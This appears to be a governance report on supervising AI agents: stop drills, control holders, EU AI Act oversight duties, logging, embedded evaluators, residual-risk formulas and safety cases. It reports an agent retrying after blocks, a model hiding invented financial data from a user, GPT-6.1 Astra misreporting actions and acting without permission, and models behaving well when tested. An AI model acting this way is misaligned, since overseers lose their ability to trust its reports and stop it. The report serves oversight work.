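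Organisations that use a model for security work may lose part of their own defence when it is suspended. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that Anthropic suspended its latest models in June 2026, having opened one of them, Mythos, to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. OpenAI accepts that its monitoring of Astra will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but tasks that run through the API stop. A company that builds unattended agents on the API therefore needs a plan for half-finished work.

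The more a stop costs, the surer staff should be that something is wrong before they order one. Suppose pausing the refund tool for an hour costs the shop £50 in staff time and delayed refunds, and a real fraud would take £360 in that hour. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above about 14%. If the only control stops every agent in the company at a cost of £2,000, using it would cost more than the fraud even if the manager were certain the fraud was real. A cheap, narrow pause lets staff act early on weak evidence, which is useful because many alerts are false.

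### Stop drills

An organisation can find out how long it takes to stop an agent by practising. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from an agent that an attacker has taken over. A practice stop could apply the same approach to an agent that goes wrong for any reason.

The shop might run a copy of the refund agent against a test payment service and have it start making false refunds without telling the manager when. The organisers would record when the alert appeared, when she decided to act and when the last refund went through. If she pressed stop at 2.06 pm and refunds continued until 2.31 pm, the stop would have been slow to propagate, and training her to respond faster would not fix that. The organisers should then look for waiting refunds, running sub-agents, the nightly job and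 tokens that still work.

The drill should include restoring the data and restarting the agent, because either can fail even when the stop has worked. Some drills should take place at night, when the manager is away from her desk and has only a phone. A drill like this, using an inbox of copied emails as large as Yue's own, would have revealed the difficulty she had. She spent weeks using the agent on a small test inbox, which gave her evidence that it usually behaved as it should but no practice in stopping it when it didn't.

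## Who should hold the controls

A stop button works only if someone is available, knows what is going wrong and has the authority to press it. The user near the task, the deploying organisation's central staff, the platform provider's staff, and outside evaluators or public authorities could each fill this role, and each sees a different part of what an agent does.

### An incident at 2 a.m.

Suppose the shop's agent also answers customers' questions about orders overnight. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the order-lookup tool's supplier releases a faulty update, and the tool starts returning the wrong customer's record. Every call the agent makes is within its permissions, but it emails one customer a minute, and each email contains a stranger's name, address and recent purchases.

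| Possible holder | What they see at 2 a.m. | What they can do | Whom they need to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (here, a customer) | One strange email, if awake | End their own conversation | The shop |
| Shop's central staff | An alert, if someone is on call | Suspend the email tool | The platform provider, the tool's supplier, the regulator and affected customers |
| Platform provider | The same fault in forty shops | Block the faulty tool for all of them | Every affected shop |
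| Outside evaluator or authority | Nothing until someone reports it | Investigate later | The public, if its rules allow |

If nobody acts until the manager starts work at 8 a.m., the agent sends 360 of these emails. An on-call engineer who suspends the email tool at 2.20 keeps the number to about 20. The platform provider's night staff could keep it to about 10 by blocking the lookup tool at 2.10, but only if the shop's contract lets them act without asking first.

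Under UK data protection law, the shop must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of such a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The regulator depends on the shop to report the breach, much as the Australian government depended on OpenAI to report the Medicare breach.

### Strengths and failures of each holder

Users know what they asked the agent to do. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*, a July 2026 note from France's AI and digital council (CIANum) and its data protection authority (CNIL), suggests giving users a kill switch and letting them choose which actions need their approval. The note cites the Meta researcher who could not stop her agent from her phone, and her case also shows the danger of relying on the user alone.

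Users also set up agents that nobody else supervises. JD Supra's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* reports that Spain's data protection authority warns about this and advises organisations never to let one system process uncontrolled input, access sensitive information and act autonomously at once. The clerk who connected a model to the shop's inbox had combined all three, probably without realising it.

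Central staff can set rules for everyone. The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency, according to a case study published by IMDA. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, while those at higher levels may need testing and a review by the company's system architects. MSD also restricts agents built into purchased software to the vendor's own system by default, because vendors may not have tested what their agents do elsewhere. But central staff are not involved in the daily work, so they may not know which job a user meant by "cancel my job". They may also have nobody on duty at night.

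A platform provider can spot a fault that affects many customers and often has staff working at all hours. But it knows little about what each customer is trying to do, so it may stop too much. Google's suspension of Railway's account, for instance, took down services for Railway's customers. A provider may also be slow to disclose a fault in its own product.

Outsiders have less reason to protect a product or finish a task, and they can question habits that insiders no longer notice. But they usually get involved late and see only what the company shows them.

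More than one party needs to be able to act in the 2 a.m. incident. The shop could let both its on-call engineer and the platform provider suspend the email or lookup tool, but limit the provider to faults described in the contract. Only the shop should be able to restart either tool, because it is responsible to its customers if the fault returns.

### Suppliers in Singapore's framework

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework distinguishes platform providers, tooling providers, and the system providers and app developers who build finished agents. The distinction matters in the 2 a.m. incident because the tooling provider caused the fault and the platform provider could block it across many shops, but a firm that built the agent for the shop might not be able to block it.

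IMDA holds deployers accountable throughout and leaves the detailed division of duties to contracts, which it says should cover security, performance guarantees and data protection. Besides tool-call logs and a separate identity for each agent, it tells deployers to ask outside suppliers for API keys limited to what the agent needs, a history of what the agent accessed, and disclosures about what the agent can do and how it handles data.

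If a supplier can't provide these features, IMDA suggests considering another product or building the agent in-house. The features would help the shop find out what happened at 2 a.m., but they don't include a stop control that works across suppliers. The shop would have to negotiate that separately, along with a phone number that somebody answers at night.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

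The EU's AI Act divides human oversight of high-risk systems between providers and deployers. A provider under the Act develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. This may be a different company from the platform provider. A bank that builds a high-risk agent on a purchased platform for its own use would usually be both provider and deployer.

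Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. The Article sets no time limit for that halt.

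Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that assigns oversight to someone without the authority to stop the system would therefore breach the Article. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

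These duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for certain systems built into physical products, according to Dastra, a privacy software company.

Many agents will remain outside them even then. CIANum notes that the Act applies to agents but has no rules specific to them, so an agent's autonomy does not by itself make it high-risk. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education and credit, so it probably includes an agent that ranks job applicants but not the shop's refund agent.

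CIANum points to Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone when they have legal or similarly significant effects. The restriction still applies if a person merely confirms the machine's decision, because human involvement has to be real and able to affect the result. A recruiter who approves an agent's rejections without reading them would not satisfy the rule.

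### Why one person should not hold every power

Separation of duties means dividing powers so that no one person can both misuse a system and hide the misuse. Suppose the shop's manager can change the agent's rules, approve refunds and edit the logs. She could raise the refund limit to £1,000, approve a refund to a friend, restore the old limit and delete the evidence. A thief with her password could do the same. If a security engineer must approve rule changes and neither of them can edit the logs, she would need the engineer's help to raise the limit, and the logs would keep a record of what they did.

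| Power | Suggested holder | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| View logs | On-call staff for their own agents; investigators for a named incident | The platform records who opened what |
| Change rules | Product team proposes, security team approves | Nobody approves their own change |
| Stop an agent | Anyone on call, acting alone | Manager reviews the stop afterwards |
| Restart an agent | Manager who answers for it, with an engineer's confirmation of the fix | Whoever caused the fault cannot approve the restart alone |

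Stopping an agent should require only one person, because the agent can do more harm while that person waits for a second. In the 2 a.m. incident, the agent sends another customer's details to a stranger every minute until someone stops it. Restarting the agent can usually wait until morning, and it requires someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk.

In IMDA's example of how to divide the work, senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and monitor them, and security teams set baseline protections and test them. The example doesn't cover who may restart an agent after an incident.

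PwC Singapore divides responsibility in a similar way for an agent that drafts sections of internal reports. One person is accountable for how the firm uses the agent, a technology risk team advises on controls, a team called the AI Factory builds and monitors it, and specialists review the drafts. The AI Factory monitors its own work, so it may have to report its own mistakes. That is tolerable when a specialist reads every draft before anyone relies on it, but a separate team should read the alerts for an agent that makes payments.

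Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses technology to enforce a division of powers over its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that states which employee records the agent may use and how much it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms, and a tamper-resistant ledger records each step. The agent cannot raise its own limit, but the director could still set it too high.

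A shop with three employees cannot staff four separate roles. It could still have the platform notify the owner of every rule change and keep the logs where the manager cannot edit them. Even in a large company, two people can collude, and a second person who approves changes without reading them adds little protection.

### Full logs and people's privacy

After the 2 a.m. incident, the shop needs the text of every email to work out whose details went to whom. With a log of only tool names and times, the shop would know that 20 emails went out but would not know whom to notify. This is a strong argument for full logging, but a full log is another copy of the leaked details, and it also contains everything customers told the agent on ordinary days.

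Logs can also undermine access controls. City Developments, a Singapore property company, had testers use seven accounts to check whether its internal agent gave users information they had no right to see, such as giving a hotel's revenue to someone limited to property data. Even if the agent refuses every such request, anyone who can open a finance director's traces can read the same figures there.

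Employees also have reason to worry about what agent monitoring reveals about them. An employee who asks a human resources agent about sick leave may reveal an illness to whoever reads the trace. IMDA recommends tracking how quickly reviewers respond and which reviewers make unusual decisions. This helps detect careless approval, but it also measures individual workers. If managers use the figures to set pay or discipline people, employees may turn to unregistered agents, and the organisation would see less of what agents do.

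The French note from CIANum proposes that users be able to see, for each task, which personal data the system used, which agents and outside services took part, what they exchanged and in what order. It also recommends that users choose what data agents can access, and that each agent have its own memory that other agents cannot open automatically.

The note distinguishes an agent's context, which the system deletes when a process ends, from its memory, which persists. A user who deletes a sensitive file from a shared folder may not know whether a copy remains in an agent's memory. CIANum therefore suggests limiting the size of memories and having their contents expire automatically or be replaced by newer information. The note sets no retention period for logs and doesn't specify which staff may read them. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* stresses that the note is exploratory and does not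 state definitive regulatory expectations.

The CNIL's general rules fill part of that gap. They require an organisation to set a precise retention period suited to the type of information and the purpose of the file, and to limit access to authorised people (CNIL, 2026). For high-risk systems, Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to keep automatically generated logs that are under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

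An organisation can follow IMDA's advice that nobody should be able to delete records of an agent's failures and still limit how long it keeps them. It can prevent deletion before a fixed date and automate it afterwards. If it protects its logs with a chain of codes, it can calculate the chain from a code for each entry instead of from the entry's text. It can then delete the text and check that the rest of the chain is intact.

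It can also collect less data. Terminal 3's agent receives reference numbers instead of salaries and bank details, so its trace need not contain them. The shop could keep amounts, times and order numbers for a year but message text for only 60 days, or longer for incidents. However, a pattern of unfair refusals discovered in month six would then be harder to investigate.

### Outside evaluators inside AI laboratories

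When an AI laboratory runs its own agents on its own platform, no separate company checks its work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Outsiders would need the same access as an employee to check, for example, whether monitors cover every internal deployment. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but it is right that the July attack came from agents in internal tests.

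In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators with this kind of access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access.

METR's team has six people, with company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant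 control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR is at the third level. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

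Anthropic chooses its evaluators, which weakens their independence. It says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay for the work of another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it has run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic's money, but it still has a reason to keep a business partner happy. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

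Six people is also a small team for the task. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs contrasts the six with the teams of resident examiners at large banks, and expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. They could use their time better by choosing samples themselves, for example by planting test actions in workloads that Anthropic did not select.

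OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. It presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which AI companies voluntarily signed in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and finds OpenAI's claim plausible, but argues that Altman made a much stronger pledge of employee-level access, which the arrangement does not meet.

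The rights that Anthropic has announced for METR cover access and publication, but not intervention. If METR's staff saw an agent breaking into another company's systems at 2 a.m., they would have to find someone at Anthropic to stop it.

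## When the remaining risk can be accepted

The shop's approval gate, monitor and stop button will each fail some of the time, so someone has to decide whether the refund agent should run. That person is the risk owner, who has the authority to accept or refuse the remaining risk. At the shop, the risk owner might be the head of operations, who earns no bonus for closing complaints.

### The decision in order

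For the refund agent, the decision could take five steps:

1. Define the use. The agent refunds damaged goods up to £100 and emails customers about their orders.
2. Estimate the harm without controls. Staff use old complaints and test runs to work out how many wrongful refunds and misdirected emails the agent would produce in a year if nobody checked it.
3. Test the controls. Staff plant wrongful refunds, count how many the monitor flags, and time a practice stop.
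4. Estimate what remains after the controls have worked as well as they did in the tests.
5. Decide. The head of operations accepts the risk, restricts the use or refuses it.

A team that never estimates the uncontrolled harm cannot tell whether a quiet month came from good controls or from a lack of fraudsters.

IMDA's framework is most useful at the start. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* explains that organisations first decide whether a task suits an agent, then limit the tools and systems the agent can reach. GovTech, the statutory board that develops Singapore's digital government services, gives more detail on choosing controls in its Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. GovTech's *Controls for agentic systems* describes a register of 46 risks, with recommended controls at three levels. Teams must adopt Level 0 controls as written,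 may adapt Level 1 controls, and should consider Level 2 controls, especially for high-risk systems.

One of the 46 risks is prompt injection through a malicious website. At Level 0, GovTech tells teams to use a structured search service instead of scraping web pages, and to filter inputs for attacks. At Level 1, it recommends favouring verified sites. Some risk remains even with all three controls, because a filter trained on past attacks may miss new ones. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, GovTech calls for further technical and organisational measures. Sometimes no affordable measure will be enough, and the risk owner has to reject the proposed use.

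The Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which federal agencies use for their information systems, is strongest on the final decision. A senior "authorising official" receives the security plan, the results of control tests, and a list of unfixed weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official can authorise the system, with or without conditions, or refuse. Staff can prepare the decision, but the official cannot delegate it. An authorisation either has an end date or depends on continuous monitoring.

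Article 9 of the EU AI Act will legally require providers of high-risk systems to manage risk once the postponed dates arrive. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. They must test against metrics and thresholds set in advance. They must also judge the residual risk acceptable both for each hazard and for the system overall, though the Article sets no numerical threshold for either judgement. An agent with thirty small, individually acceptable risks could fail the overall judgement.

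MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026 that also let each institution decide how much risk to accept. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, MAS expects boards and senior managers to set a clear risk appetite, meaning the amount and kinds of risk the institution is willing to bear. If a supplier's AI cannot be brought within that appetite, the institution should consider limiting, suspending or replacing it. The guidelines cover all forms of AI, and MAS will consult in 2027 on further guidance on agents.

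The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* adds that institutions must keep an inventory of their AI systems, listing approved uses and the people accountable. Risk assessments should consider how much autonomy a system has. Basic policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, as with proofreading emails. MAS expects institutions to have governance, inventories and risk assessments ready by October 2027, but gives them another year to meet its expectations on testing, monitoring and human control. A bank's estimate of residual risk during that year may therefore rest on controls it has not fully tested. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* says the November 2025 draft asked institutions to assess risk before and after controls, which would at least show how much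 they were relying on those controls.

### Estimating how many harms remain

For harms that a monitor has to detect and a person has to stop, a simple formula combines the test results:

*remaining harms = H(1 − crs)*

H is the number of harmful actions the agent attempts in a given period, c is the share of them that reaches the monitor, r is the share of those that the monitor flags, and s is the probability that a flagged action is stopped in time.

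Suppose an agent attempts 10 harmful actions a year, with c = 0.99, r = 0.8 and s = 0.5. On average, 9.9 attempts reach the monitor, which flags 7.9 of them. Staff stop half of those, just under 4, so about 6.0 harms remain. The table shows what the organisation would gain by improving one factor at a time.

| Change | Harms remaining out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| Coverage rises from 99% to 100% | 6.0 |
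| Recall rises from 80% to 100% | 5.1 |
| Chance of stopping in time rises from 50% to 90% | 2.9 |

Even with a perfect monitor, an organisation would still suffer about five harms, because half of its attempts to stop the agent would come too late. Intervening faster, or using software that blocks the action itself, prevents far more harm here than better detection.

The value of s has to be calculated from measured stops. OpenAI's 30-minute limits for raising an alert and for ruling out a false alarm are only targets. Staff could meet both targets and still take an hour, and if half of the flagged actions did their damage sooner than that, s could not exceed 0.5.

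Coverage and recall are easy to overstate too. If 99% of agent activity reaches the monitor, but four of the ten harmful attempts come from agents in the unmonitored 1%, coverage of harmful attempts is only 60%, and about 7.6 harms remain instead of 6.0. Recall measured on crude, planted frauds will also overstate recall against fraudsters who adapt.

The formula treats H as known and fixed, but an agent can add attempts by retrying after it is blocked, as OpenAI's long-running model did. Even with s at 0.9, each attempt has about a 29% chance of getting through. If an agent makes five independent attempts at the same harmful act, at least one succeeds about 82% of the time. The formula also omits rollback, which may repair some of the harm, and fixed limits, which can prevent harm without detecting the attempt.

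### Weighting harms by severity

A count of remaining harms gives a wrongful £60 refund the same weight as a leaked medical record. The shop can instead estimate the number of harms of each kind and multiply it by the cost of one such harm. In this invented example, c is 0.99 and r is 0.8 for both kinds.

| | Wrongful refunds | Emails that disclose customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a year | 100 | 2 |
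| Chance of stopping each in time | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Harms remaining | 28.7 | 1.8 |
| Cost of each | £60 | £20,000 |
| Expected annual loss | About £1,700 | About £36,800 |

The head of operations could reasonably accept the loss on refunds if the agent saves more than that in wages. She should restrict the emails. If the agent can send only fixed templates to the address on the order, it has far fewer chances to disclose anything, and the shop no longer depends on someone stopping an email in the second it takes to send.

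Expected loss is a poor guide to rare disasters. A one in a thousand chance each year of losing £10 million is an expected loss of only £10,000 a year, but losing £10 million would close the shop. Some other harms, such as serious injury, shouldn't be offset by savings elsewhere. Both kinds of harm need their own limits, which the risk owner sets before she sees the estimates.

### What a clean record proves

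Teams often have no harmful events to count. Suppose the refund agent completes 1,000 test runs without one. If each run has a probability p of harm, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, the shop can therefore be 95% confident that the harm rate is no higher than about 0.3%.

If the agent handles 50,000 requests a year, a 0.3% rate of harmful runs would mean 150 a year. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without harm.

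The bound also assumes that testers notice every harmful event. If they notice only a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(nd). At 80% detection, 1,000 apparently clean runs are consistent with a harm rate of up to about 0.4%, and at 10% detection, up to 3%. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, d may be close to zero for the harms that matter most, and the clean runs would then provide almost no evidence that the harm rate is low.

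The runs also have to be independent. A thousand runs built from 20 old complaints mostly show how the agent handles those 20 complaints. Runs of an earlier version are weaker evidence about the current one, so a model update can make a long record without failures much less useful.

### GovTech's coding agents and OpenClaw

GovTech restricted the use of coding agents when it first rolled them out in the Singapore government, then relaxed the restrictions later. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the agents, only on low-risk systems, and without connections to external tool servers. During this phase, GovTech built central logging, monitoring and a safe way to connect approved tools, and tested its guardrails against possible attacks. According to Rajah & Tann, the lessons also helped GovTech fix technical faults and reduce the mental load on people who approve actions.

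The first phase relied mainly on exclusions because GovTech was still building the safeguards for wider use. Starting with exclusions and adding safeguards later is sound when a mistake would do little damage. However, a low number of reported incidents in that phase would be weaker evidence of safety, because gaps in logging could have hidden some. The remaining risk was that an agent would damage a low-risk system or mislead an approver. GovTech's published account gives no incident rate for judging how large that risk was or whether it had fallen by the time the rollout widened.

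The decision was harder for OpenClaw because users could install it before anyone had restricted it. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) describes it as an experimental system that began as a hobby project. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to it, over 100 of them rated high and over 10 critical. By default, the agent could open any file available to the user who installed it, and it saved its logs to a folder that the computer cleared at each restart.

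IMDA's controls were advisory. It recommended running OpenClaw on a separate device or cloud instance, keeping real credentials in a service that the agent could not read, and putting the stop switch, network rules and logging beyond the agent's reach. It also advised users to test their restrictions by asking the agent to do forbidden things, because a network rule may exist without taking effect.

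IMDA was clearer about which uses to avoid. It advised companies to keep the open-source version out of critical production systems and systems that handle sensitive data. For individuals, the uses to avoid included financial transactions.

IMDA acknowledged that these measures left some risk. Standard ways of giving agents detailed, role-based permissions were still in development, so users could not restrict an agent as tightly as they might want. Attackers could plant harmless-looking instructions in an agent's memory on different days, which would later combine into a harmful one. Agents might also solve problems in unintended ways. IMDA wrote that accepting these risks should be "an intentional decision", not the result of default settings that users had overlooked. But it left that decision to users, many of whom had no way to estimate H, c, r or s.

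### Three standards of acceptance

The most cautious standard is the six-agency advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks until security practices mature. It doesn't depend on a correct estimate of an error rate, which helps when nobody has good estimates. However, the agencies set no test for when practices are mature, and a low-risk use can become riskier. If the refund agent gains access to the customer database, the shop may still think of it as the agent it approved for refunds.

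Other organisations accept risk case by case, using evidence from operation. Dayos, for example, keeps its agent away from production changes until safeguards have proved effective. This evidence is more relevant than a laboratory test because it comes from the agent's real work. But evidence about rare harms accumulates slowly, as the 3/n bound shows, and it is unacceptable to wait for disasters to happen in order to estimate their frequency.

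Published incident reports do little to fill that gap. In September, OpenAI released six reports of unauthorised behaviour, including one about a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, OpenAI said the reports did not show how often such behaviour occurred. A risk owner can use them to decide what to test for, but not to determine H.

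The most demanding standard requires a safety case before work continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used them for years. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone must separately define unacceptable risk before anyone can judge the argument.

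The right standard depends mostly on the worst plausible outcome. Operating evidence is enough for the refund agent, because a cap limits each day's loss to an amount the shop can survive. A hospital that cannot yet measure its monitor's recall should keep its agents on low-risk work. A laboratory whose agents could break into other companies should have to make the case that the risk is acceptable before it runs them, because the loss has no cap and the people who would be harmed have not agreed to the risk.

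### Safety cases at AI laboratories

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI adopted this position for part of its work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a reactor.

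The guidelines cover how developers train models to behave, contain them and monitor them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include thresholds that block progress if a model recognises too often that it is being tested, records that nobody can alter, and alerts that pause a run automatically. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. The operational part calls for written dissents describing how a run might fail, a review of whether the list of remaining risks is complete, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and technical staff to the approvers, so that one layer of management does not hold every veto. He also doubts that following the whole list would amount to a safety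 case for a sufficiently advanced system.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. These bodies all belong to OpenAI or the foundation, so outside scrutiny depends on the four assessors that OpenAI engaged that month.

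Apollo Research's assignment shows how outsiders could test such an argument. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo will examine four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not draw out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Like the 3/n bound, the claim about internal use depends heavily on detection. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so a lack of observed attempts is weaker evidence that Astra made none.

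OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a laboratory refusing a risk. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the model's release after internal tests. Mowshowitz quotes the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was less honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions.

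Both faults weaken the controls around an agent as well as the agent itself. A user who reads a false report of what the agent did has no reason to stop it, and if the agent does not ask permission, she cannot refuse it. So refusing to release the model was sensible. But the reported reasons show that the model was worse than its predecessor, not that the predecessor's risk was acceptable. A company that checks only for regressions could keep releasing models with the same serious fault.

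Anthropic publishes its own judgements of remaining risk in risk reports. SecureBio's review of the August edition covers only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, not the report's conclusions about agents. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed in August that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused external cyber evaluations and some of its training environments. The pauses are a reason to ask for test results whenever a developer makes such a claim, though they do not prove that Anthropic's guardrails had failed.

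US agencies have since published voluntary practices for training and evaluating highly capable agents. Under the practices, organisations should start or resume work only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Before a restart, organisations should confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. The practices include specific checks for leaders but don't set a limit on how much risk they should accept.

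### An acceptance record

A risk owner should record what she accepted and on what evidence, so that others can tell when her decision no longer applies. Here is an invented record for the refund agent:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Refunds up to £100 on orders delivered within thirty days; template emails only |
| Versions | Refund agent 14, refund policy 6, monitor 3, and the exact model version |
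| Tested coverage | 198 of 200 planted actions reached the monitor |
| Tested recall | Monitor flagged 80 of 100 planted wrongful refunds |
| Measured stop time | 4 minutes by day, 22 minutes at night, until the last refund stopped |
| Known gaps | Unfair refusals; faked photographs; agents set up outside the platform |
| Remaining harm | About 29 wrongful refunds a year, costing £1,700; daily cap of £2,000 |
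| Owner and decision | Head of operations; accepted with the email restriction |
| Expiry | 90 days after signature |
| Events that withdraw acceptance | New model or tool; recall below 70% in a monthly test; monitor down for ten minutes; any disclosure of customer data |

The record includes counts as well as percentages because a recall estimate based on 80 out of 100 is only moderately precise. The true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. The stop times come from drills.

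The record should include known gaps, even those nobody can quantify. The estimate of 29 wrongful refunds excludes refunds supported by faked photographs, because the testers never tried any. If the owner thinks fakes are likely, she can require a person to approve refunds that rely on a photograph until the monitor has been tested on fakes.

The platform also needs to enforce expiry. It could tie the agent's credentials to the acceptance record, so that the agent loses access to the payment service on day 91 unless the owner signs again. The events that withdraw acceptance should suspend the agent in the same way. Otherwise a busy owner can unintentionally let an old decision stay in force for a year, through three model updates.

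### Whether controls make an unsafe use look approved

Critics object that this process can lead to the approval of unsafe uses. A committee might see a monitor with 99% coverage, a stop button, an approval gate and a signed record, and conclude that the agent is under control. But in the earlier example, an agent whose monitor had 99% coverage and 80% recall still completed six of its ten harmful actions. Controls can also encourage people to take more risk. A manager who would not let the agent make £1,000 refunds unsupervised may agree once it has a monitor.

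David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI supports the objection. He led the writing of the safety reports for the company's major launches, 12 of them according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. In an essay published in October, he argued that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough and that the problem was their culture more than any missing rule. Mowshowitz agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that people determined to game a rule will find a way. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's view is one person's, but few people were better placed to know how a launch can have a thorough safety report and still seem careless to the report's author.

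Samadi's *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* separates the quality of a document from confidence in its evidence. A well-organised document may not give readers access to the evidence. The acceptance record has the same weakness, because an owner can fill in every field with figures from tests that were too easy.

In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, internal tests led a company to give up a planned release. Defenders can cite this as evidence that a review can end in refusal, but it does not show that the approvals in other reviews were right.

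An organisation can test the objection on its own reviewers. It could send them an invented proposal with a serious flaw, such as a stop time measured only until the manager clicks, not until the agent stops, and see whether they refuse it. It could also give two groups of reviewers the same use and estimate of remaining harm, but show only one group the list of controls behind the estimate. If that group approves more often, the controls are reassuring reviewers more than their effect on the risk justifies.

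The organisation should also compare its past estimates with what happened. If the estimates in a year's acceptance records totalled 12 incidents and staff found 30, the estimates were almost certainly too low, and the organisation should review every use it approved on similar reasoning. Finding only 10 would be encouraging if planted tests showed that staff were noticing most incidents.
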